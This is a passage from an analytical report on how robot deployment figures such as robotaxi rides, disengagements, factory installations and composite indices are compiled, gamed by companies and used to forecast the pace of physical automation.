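The better software appears 31% worse, and moving the cars back to the suburbs appears to nearly double their reliability. Statisticians correct for this by holding the mix of work constant. With the first year's mix, the better software would need 95 interventions per million miles, or one every 10,526 miles, twice the original distance between interventions. The correction requires separate mileage for each kind of street, which California never collected on its disengagement forms.

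Industry averages also change when companies leave the data. Suppose two companies drive equal distances, one with two collisions per million miles and the other with six, for an average of four. If the worse company shuts down, the average falls to two, although no car has improved. An average of American robotaxi companies would have changed this way when Cruise left. If the best performer leaves instead, the average gets worse. California's disengagement data, for example, no longer include Waymo's commercial miles.

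Companies also tend to announce successful pilots and say little about those that customers cancelled, so a collection of press releases will overstate how well robots work at a typical site.

### Once a figure brings a reward

A figure that nobody acts on may be inaccurate, but nobody has a reason to distort it. Once investors or regulators reward a figure, companies have an incentive to improve it in the easiest way they can. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

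The easiest way to raise a deployment figure may be to define it loosely. The Road to Autonomy's *Not All Miles Are Created Equal* complains that some companies use marketing terms that imply driverless operation when a person aboard can still take control. It proposes that companies publish separate running totals of supervised and unsupervised miles. It praises Tesla for publishing its supervised total, now over 12 billion miles, but notes that even Tesla does not publish an unsupervised one.

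Companies can also improve a figure by changing how the robot behaves. If investors rewarded a low number of remote sessions, a company could make its cars wait longer before asking for help. Sessions per mile would fall, but more cars would sit stopped in the road. Gao and colleagues add that a robot denied help may also fail to finish its task. California's new hard-braking reports create a similar incentive because they cover only braking above 5 metres per second squared. A company could tune its cars to brake just below that threshold, even in the rare cases where harder braking would be safer.

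A company can also stop publishing a figure. Baidu reported quarterly ride totals before the Wuhan stall and omitted them from its next two quarterly releases, while still reporting cities and kilometres. It has not said why, and the reason may be commercial. But if companies publish a figure only while it looks good, the published series will overstate progress.

Some of these tactics become visible when a company publishes a second figure. Suppose a company with 1,000 cars gives 20 rides per car per day. If investors reward fleet size, the company can add 500 cars that mostly sit idle and report a fleet 50% larger. But if total rides stay the same, rides per car drop to about 13. Improving both figures is much harder, because the company needs real passengers for the extra cars.

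### The Road to Autonomy Indices

A composite of many figures might be harder to distort than one or two. In June 2026 the research firm Autnmy AI, which publishes The Road to Autonomy, launched indices that rank robotaxi companies, self-driving truck operators, licensors of driving software and delivery-robot firms. According to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, each company gets a score from 0 to 100 based on autonomous operations, scale, revenue, commercial partnerships, manufacturing and safety transparency. The first three make up 70% of the total. A proprietary AI system calculates the scores from public and licensed data and updates them every 12 hours.

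The weights favour driverless service that earns money over demonstrations, which excludes much of the industry's publicity. The ranking of Verne, a Croatian robotaxi service, suggests that this partly works. *Veliko priznanje za Rimčev Verne*, in Večernji list, reports that Verne came 14th in July with 17.8 points, while its cars still carried safety operators. It scored 48 for commercial progress, 35 for manufacturing and 45 for safety. These categories make up the remaining 30% of the total, so they gave Verne between 10.5 and 14.4 of its 17.8 points, depending on how Autnmy AI divides that share among them. Most of its score therefore came from partnerships, production plans and disclosure rather than from its record on the road.

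First place changed at least three times between the launch on 17 June and July. Axios reported Waymo in first place at the launch. According to 陳, in *打敗Waymo！百度蘿蔔快跑奪美機構評比全球Robotaxi榜首 前五名中國企業佔三席*, Baidu led by 81.7 points to 77.6 on 23 June, and a day later Waymo was back in front with 79.3. In July Baidu led again, by 81.3 to 78. Baidu's score must have fallen by at least 2.4 points in one day in June, far too fast to reflect a change in how its cars drive. News may explain some of the movement, since Waymo's recall of about 3,900 robotaxis over freeway construction zones made headlines on 18 June.

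Gaps of a few points also depend on the weights. Suppose one company scores 90 on each of the first three categories and 50 on the others, while a rival scores 80 on everything. With the index's 70% weight on the first three, the rival wins by 80 to 78. If the weight were 80%, the first company would win by 82 to 80. Neither weighting is obviously wrong. The same publisher's earlier ranking, The Road to Autonomy's *Special Edition* (2024), stated that it reflected the publisher's opinion. An algorithm applies its weights more consistently than an editor would, but somebody still has to choose them.

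The input data are uncertain too. Axios first reported 250,000 weekly rides and 1,500 cars for Waymo, then corrected this to more than 500,000 rides and 3,500 cars. The recall announced a day after the launch covered about 400 more cars than the corrected count, possibly because it included cars that were not in service.

Baidu topped the index twelve weeks after the Wuhan stall, in a period for which it never published a ride total. That result may be fair for an index whose stated goal is to measure commercial viability. But because the index adds its categories together, a high score on scale can outweigh a serious failure. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not rank their three service robots. They recommend a shared procedure for choosing and documenting measures, and they make safety mandatory. Their method gives no single overall score, but it keeps a good result in one category from hiding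 a bad one in another.

The composite score mixes capability and economics, which readers need to separate to judge robot progress. Publishing all six category scores over time would be more useful than publishing only the total, since a rise in operations with no change in partnerships would be some evidence of better driving.

### Grading the figures

The grades below are judgements based on how each figure's producers compile it and how it has changed over time. "Delay" is the usual time between an improvement in the robots and a visible change in the figure. Independence is high when someone other than the robot's maker or operator collects or checks the number.

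The figures easiest to compare over time tend to be the least sensitive to capability. Factory installations have a stable definition, but they mostly follow investment. Units per hour rises within weeks when a robot gets a better gripper, but published rates seldom cover the same work. Driverless rides and crashes per mile do fairly well on most criteria, but only for robotaxis, and mainly where a regulator collects the data.

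| Figure | Comparable over time | Independence | Sensitive to capability | Delay | Ease of gaming | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units per hour | Low | Low | High | Weeks | Easy | Goods and sites differ, and sellers can choose which hour to publish |
| Miles per disengagement (California, to 2025) | Low | Medium | Medium | Up to a year | Easy | Companies filed yearly and decided which takeovers counted |
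| Robots per remote operator | Low | Low | Medium | Months | Easy | Larger fleets raise the ratio, and companies decide who counts as an operator |
| Factory robot installations | High | Medium | Low | Years | Hard | A trade body checks suppliers' reports, but investment cycles drive the total |
| Robotaxi fleet size | Medium | Low | Medium | Months or years | Moderate | Serious failures halt growth, but so can permits and money, and idle cars count |
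| Paid driverless rides | High | Medium | Medium | Months | Moderate | Each ride is a finished job, but cheap fares and new permits also add rides |
| Crashes per mile | Medium | High | High | Months or years | Moderate | Companies must report crashes, but rare events need many miles and easy routes lower the rate |
| Humanoid shipments | Low | Low | Low | Months | Easy | Robots for laboratories and displays count the same as robots at work |
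| Cost per task | Medium | Low | Medium | Months | Moderate | Prices and working hours affect it, and companies choose which costs to include |
| Road to Autonomy Indices | Low | Medium | Low | Unclear | Moderate | The method is proprietary, and partnerships earn points |

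## What do these figures imply for forecasts of physical automation?

A simple way to forecast automation is to take a figure's recent growth rate and assume it will continue. The result depends heavily on which figure and which months the forecaster picks.

### Doubling times

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate from a to b in T months doubles every T × ln 2 / ln(b / a) months. The table applies this formula to Waymo's rides and to the IFR's robot counts, including the service-robot shipments in its *Press Releases* (2026).

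| Figure | Period | Growth over the period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots in use | 2025 | 9% | 8 years |
| Factory robots installed per year | 2025 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Factory robots installed per year | 2022 to 2025 | 9% | 24 years |
| Professional service robots shipped per year | 2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Waymo's paid rides per week | May 2024 to February 2026 | 700% | 7 months |
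| Waymo's paid rides per week | February to October 2026 | 25% | 25 months |
| Waymo's rides in California | September 2025 to September 2026 | 50% | 21 months |

Someone could cite accurate figures from the first row to argue that physical automation is slow, or from the fifth to argue that it is fast. The choice of dates matters almost as much as the choice of figure. The doubling time for installations more than triples if the period starts in 2022, a record year, instead of 2024, and Waymo's also more than triples if the period starts in February 2026.

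According to World Journal's *Waymo預估：年底付費搭乘次數可望逾百萬*, Waymo expected in February to pass one million paid rides by the end of 2026. This must mean a million a week, since it was already giving 400,000 a week. At the faster rate, doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 1.1 million a week by late December, so the target assumed almost no slowdown.

Waymo's growth slowed. It was giving just over 500,000 rides a week in October. The latest independent figure, from California's regulator, is about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, which Hubbard calculates is only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. If Waymo's total was 500,000 rides a week and California stayed at its September level, the other markets would have to grow from about 143,000 rides a week to 643,000 in three months for the total to reach 1 million. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides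 in November. It will almost certainly miss the target.

The gap widens quickly. From 500,000 rides a week in October 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 58 million a week four years later, and a 25-month doubling time gives 1.9 million. Providing 58 million rides a week would take about 460,000 cars at Waymo's present 18 rides per car per day. Stumpf relays a plan to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would also require a return to the earlier pace. The fleet would have to double about every six months, whereas between February and October it was doubling about every 19 months.

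Running totals are a particularly poor basis for a growth rate. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities by the end of June and was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, the total would double in about 16 months even if the cars' weekly mileage did not grow.

Growth in factory robots has slowed too. IFR's *World Robotics 2022* (2022) reported that the stock of industrial robots had grown by 14% a year from 2016 to 2021. The 2023 edition gave 13% a year for 2017 to 2022, and the 2025 edition gave 11% for 2019 to 2024. Growth was 9% in 2025, so the doubling time has lengthened from about five years to eight. The IFR now forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations rise evenly between those years, its 12-year formula would give a stock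 of about 6.9 million at the end of 2029, which is growth of just under 8% a year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The IFR publishes its forecasts with its statistics, so outsiders can check them. The table compares nine forecasts with the number of robots that factories later installed.

| Forecast published | Year forecast | Forecast | Installed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2021 | over 600,000 | 526,000 | 14% too high |
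| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | 6% too high |
| 2022 | 2022 | 570,000 | 553,000 | 3% too high |
| 2022 | 2023 | 614,000 | 541,000 | 13% too high |
| 2022 | 2024 | 653,000 | 542,000 | 20% too high |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | 603,000 | 14% too high |
| 2023 | 2023 | over 590,000 | 541,000 | 9% too high |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | 11% too high |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | 5% too low |

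The 2018 forecast is from the IFR's *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018). The trade magazine Drives & Controls reported the 2019 forecast, and both 2023 forecasts are from Müller (2023), in *World Robotics 2023*.

Eight of the nine forecasts were too high. A forecaster in October 2022 who assumed that installations would stay at the 2021 level, then estimated at 517,000, would have missed the next four years by an average of 7.5%, compared with 13% for the IFR. The IFR had expected the post-pandemic boom to continue, but purchases levelled off, even though robots did not become less capable between 2022 and 2024.

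The one forecast that was too low shows how much the world total depends on China. Müller thought in 2025 that growth of around 10% there was achievable, which would have meant about 325,000 robots. Chinese factories installed 354,000, and the extra 29,000 is about the amount by which worldwide installations exceeded the forecast. He also warned that events in the second quarter of that year, when the United States raised its tariffs, made reliable forecasting "more than challenging".

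The IFR represents the robot industry, and robot makers have sponsored its yearbook covers (ABB in 2023 and FANUC in 2025). It may therefore lean towards optimism, but its forecast errors could equally come from the common habit of assuming a boom will continue. The IFR deserves some credit for publishing numbers that anyone can check.

Early promises about robotaxis missed by much more. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla began its autonomous rides only in 2025. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, and that they could serve a million trips a day. In October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and gave a little over 70,000 rides a day. The 2018 plan implied 50 trips per car per day, about twice as many as Waymo's cars now make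 in California.

Sceptics have a track record as well. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, published dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, though he also included a section headed "What I Nearly Got Wrong".

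Most of Brooks's predictions about self-driving cars take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so when progress is slow, a cautious forecaster can be right many times without ever saying when something will happen. Brooks predicted, for example, that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's service already looks much like this, and whether it counts depends on how much help a "driverless" car may get from remote staff. In a later post, Brooks writes that he has "pre-called" three of his self-driving predictions, judging them before their dates arrived.

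### The fast case

Some forecasters expect far faster growth than any of these records show, and they do not base their forecasts on extrapolating deployments. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that physical production will speed up sharply once AI can do the cognitive work that people now do. They call the paper a rough research note and expect this industrial growth to start after AI's own rapid improvement and to be slower.

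In the first of three stages in Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion*, AI directs human workers. The paper estimates that better guidance could double what each worker produces, better-run organisations could triple output, and the number of manual workers could double. Together these would raise output 12-fold, which the paper rounds to about 10. In the second stage, AI-directed robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar measure this stage by the time the number of robots takes to double. They think this doubling time could start at about a year, given full automation of cognitive work and present-day physical technology. A third stage, based on nanotechnology, is more speculative.

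Damon Binder reaches a similar rate using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry to make its products. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he estimates that an economy with free labour would double in roughly a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

A made-up example shows why the doubling time can be so short. Suppose an economy has $100 billion of machines and buildings. Each year they produce $80 billion of goods after subtracting the cost of materials, and $10 billion of them wears out. If nobody has to be paid and the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If the owners reinvest only half of the $80 billion, growth falls to 30% and doubling takes more than two years. In today's economy, wages and household spending take most of what is left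 after materials, which is one reason growth is a few per cent a year.

The subtitle of *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that robots will proliferate "if AI reaches the point where it can do the cognitive work humans do". The calculation depends on this condition but does not test it. An input-output table lists the steel and electricity a factory buys, but not the many small jobs people do between the machines, such as freeing a jammed part or noticing a strange noise. Treating labour as free assumes that robots can do all of those jobs, and that the robots are cheap enough to leave the rest of the table roughly unchanged. Somebody who doubts that AI will soon give robots this adaptive autonomy can accept the arithmetic and still reject the forecast.

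Current deployment figures don't support the fast case, but they can't refute it either, because its trigger has not happened. They do show how far current growth is from that case. Doubling a stock of 5.1 million factory robots in one year, while replacing those that wear out, would take about 5.3 million new ones, nearly nine times the number installed in 2025. Growth on that scale would be obvious in the IFR's series despite its delays. The first stage relies on human labor, so it would show up in output per factory worker sooner than in any count of robots.

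Davidson and Hadshar, of Forethought, and Binder, of Coefficient Giving, do not sell robots. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, and Forethought's research programme assumes that AI will be transformative. Both organisations therefore have reason to find fast scenarios worth studying, though this incentive is weaker than a robot company's incentive to make sales.

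Banks have published the best-known forecasts for humanoids. Goldman Sachs projected in early 2024 that the market would reach $38 billion by 2035, up from its previous estimate of $6 billion. Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that more than a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, in a market worth $5 trillion a year. If a humanoid lasted ten years, keeping a billion in use would require 100 million new ones a year, roughly as many as the world now makes motor vehicles. Omdia counted 13,000 shipped in 2025, so shipments would have to grow by about 43% a year for 25 years to reach that rate. Banks earn fees when robot companies raise money and when investors trade their shares, so they gain from interest in the sector even if their forecasts are wrong. Goldman Sachs made its sixfold revision before humanoids had any substantial record of paid work, so the revision must rest mostly on expectations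 about technology and prices.

### The slow case

Brooks, by contrast, wrote in a 2018 post that having ideas is easy, turning them into reality is hard, and deploying them at scale is harder still. Robotaxis fit that pattern well, since the first impressive demonstrations came many years before fleets of thousands. Brooks has since added five predictions for the ten years to 2036. He expects Waymo and Zoox alone to determine whether self-driving cars succeed or are abandoned in the United States, and names the rate of human intervention as the key measure. He also expects robot hands to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

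The intervention rate is a sensible measure, but companies do not publish it in a common form. The nearest public figure, the rate per mile at which Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California, did not change between the second and third quarters of 2026. Hubbard points out that remote help therefore grows with miles driven, not with the number of rides. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, but a flat rate over several years on a similar mix of streets would support Brooks's caution.

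Brooks also has a commercial interest. He co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and buyers who expect capable humanoids soon might put off buying its robots.

The IFR's outlook is also slower than Binder's, although the IFR expects AI, machine vision and sensing to increase what robots can do. Its forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 implies growth of 7.5% a year from 2025. It attributes that growth largely to ageing populations and companies moving production to high-wage countries, both of which would raise sales even if robots did not improve.

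Rivière and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, assess tasks one at a time instead of applying a single rate to all of them. This is more work for forecasters, who must estimate when automating each task will become profitable, but an error about one task does not affect the forecasts for the others.

### A threshold forecast for stocking shelves

Firms adopt a robot when it becomes cheaper than the alternative at an acceptable risk. A forecaster can therefore estimate when that will happen for a given task, and then how fast companies could build and install the machines. That speed depends on how many robots factories can make, how long approval takes and how soon robots wear out.

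The supermarket robot that Peron and colleagues tested in 2025 can serve as an example. It took 68.2 seconds to put a can or small box on a shelf, about ten times as long as a person. Its purchase price came to $5 per working hour. Suppose one attendant on a wage of w dollars an hour looks after ten robots. Each robot then costs 5 + w/10 dollars an hour, and a person who does ten times as much work costs w. Per item, the robot costs more by a factor of:

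(5 + w/10) / (w/10) = 1 + 50/w

At $25 an hour the factor is 3, so the cost of each item the robot stocks must fall by two-thirds before the robot matches a person. If the cost falls by a fraction d each year, through faster work, cheaper machines or fewer attendants, the wait in years is:

ln(1 + 50/w) / −ln(1 − d)

Stores would adopt the robot at different times because wages differ. With a 20% fall each year, the robot becomes economical after 4.0 years in a store where workers cost $35 an hour, 4.9 years at $25 and 6.6 years at $15, so the first buyers would be in high-wage cities.

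The build-out example uses a hypothetical country with 40,000 supermarkets that could each use ten such robots, or 400,000 in all. Factories make 10,000 in the first year after approval and then increase production. The table shows estimates of when half of the 400,000 would be at work. Every input except the starting point is an assumption.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost per item | 35% | 20% | 10% |
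| Years until the robot matches a person at $25 an hour | 2.5 | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Years for safety approval and store trials | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Yearly growth in robot production | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Working life of a robot | 5 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| Years from first sales to 200,000 robots at work | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| Date when half the robots are in place | 2032 | 2037 | 2050 |

The working life of 1.7 years in the last column follows from Peron and colleagues' assumptions, since 5,000 hours at eight hours a day last about 20 months. A short working life limits the number of robots at work, which cannot exceed yearly production multiplied by working life. Keeping all 400,000 robots at work would take about 235,000 new ones a year if each lasted 1.7 years, but only 80,000 if each lasted five. Production could therefore rise steeply during the build-out and then fall sharply once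 every store had its robots.

The 18-year range reflects how little is known, though past records can narrow it a little. In the best comparison of warehouse stowing rates, robots went from 92 items an hour in 2016 to 224 in 2025, a gain of about 10% a year. The average price of a factory robot fell by about 4% a year from 2011 to 2024. Together these trends would cut the cost per item by at most 13% a year, which puts the crossing about eight years after 2025, closer to the slow column than the middle one. However, the stowing robots did different jobs in different conditions, and the price series mixes several kinds of machine. Someone who thinks learned control programs have changed the pace of progress would reasonably give these records less weight.

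A trend in sales would not help with this forecast. In the middle column, supermarkets buy almost no robots until about 2031, so anyone extrapolating from earlier sales would predict none. The useful evidence before then would be seconds per item, the share of jobs that need a person, and the price of the machine. A forecaster could also use those figures to tell early on which column was closest.

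The method assumes that costs fall smoothly, but they may drop suddenly with a new gripper or stall for years on the last few kinds of product. The alternative can also change, for example if suppliers deliver goods in trays that workers slide straight onto the shelf. The calculation covers only cans and small boxes that stand a few centimetres apart, so bags of salad would need a separate calculation.

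Getting permission takes up more of the timetable for robotaxis. World Journal reports that Waymo can map some cities and begin paid rides within a few months, but may move more slowly where cities or states lack rules for robotaxis. In February the company planned to open in Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver in the second half of the year. By November it was carrying passengers in Las Vegas and Denver, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), while a bill to open Washington to commercial robotaxis was still in dispute. A forecast based only on the number of cars would have missed the delay in Washington.

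### Why success in one domain transfers weakly

We can infer almost nothing from the supermarket forecast about robots that clean hospital rooms, even though both jobs involve moving objects in a building. A robot crosses the threshold in a particular operating domain, and each new domain can change how often it fails, what a failure costs and what it costs to have people do the work instead.

Waymo's cars, for example, had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to company figures reported by El Español. At junctions, where cars usually collide, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. These are strong results over 271 million miles. Yet in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Before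 the ban, Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its markets, and Sega reports that it went back to testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Freeways are in some ways easier to drive on than city streets because they have fewer traffic lights and pedestrians. But the driving that made the cars good at junctions gave them little practice with lanes closed by cones at 65 miles an hour. Mistakes are also more dangerous at higher speeds, so a regulator may accept an error rate on a city street that it would reject on a freeway.

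Driving experience transfers much better between similar places than to different tasks. Waymo could not open a city within months if its cars had to relearn driving in each one. El Español describes the usual sequence as mapping with human drivers, tests with specialists, and then commercial rides, with Madrid planned for 2027 and Toronto for 2028. Madrid will test how well experience from American streets carries over to a European city, and Toronto will add regular snow. A forecaster might therefore apply Waymo's record directly to another warm American suburb, allow extra years for Toronto, and ignore the record when estimating how soon a robot will stock shelves.

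Differences between objects cause similar trouble for robot arms. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot, for example, did much worse with jeans than with T-shirts. Many jobs also combine tasks. If a robot can do eight of the ten things a shop assistant does, the shop still needs assistants, though perhaps fewer.

### What general-purpose robot models could change

Several companies are trying to remove this limit with general-purpose models, control programs trained on data from many robots and tasks so that they can learn a new task from a few examples. Arkhangelskiy tested two such models, OpenPI and GR00T, in PhAIL. If the approach worked, it would affect forecasts mainly by lowering set-up costs.

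Suppose a robot arm costs $50,000 and saves a firm $75,000 in wages over five years, a net saving of $25,000. If engineers charge $100,000 to adapt the robot to the firm's products, the firm needs four arms on the same job to break even. If a general model cut the cost of adaptation to $20,000, a single arm would pay off. Firms with only one or two workers on a job could then buy robots. Most of the tasks that Svanberg and colleagues found too small to automate are jobs like these, though they studied only computer vision.

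Thresholds for different tasks would also start to move together. At present, an advance in folding towels does little to help with packing boxes, so new uses arrive one by one and total sales rise gradually. If a model made many tasks profitable within the same few years, factory capacity would become the main limit, and the build-out rows in the shelf-stocking table would matter more than the cost rows. Upgrading robots already in factories could shorten that stage. If better software and a camera made a tenth of the present stock adaptive, firms would gain about 500,000 adaptive robots without buying new arms, almost as many robots as they install in a year.

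There is little evidence that the models work this well. On PhAIL, the best general model, OpenPI, had about a third more throughput than ACT, which had learned only from the benchmark's own demonstrations. Some of that gain may come from differences in the models' design rather than from OpenPI's training on other robots and tasks. All the objects in the test had appeared in training, so it did not measure how well the models handle unfamiliar objects, which is what a general model is supposed to do best.

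A better test would measure how many demonstrations and hours of engineering time a robot needs before it can do an unfamiliar job at a customer's site to an agreed standard. If the engineering time fell from hundreds of hours to a few across many kinds of work, forecasters would have good reason to expect automation sooner in all of them. Companies know these figures for every installation they complete, but they rarely publish them.
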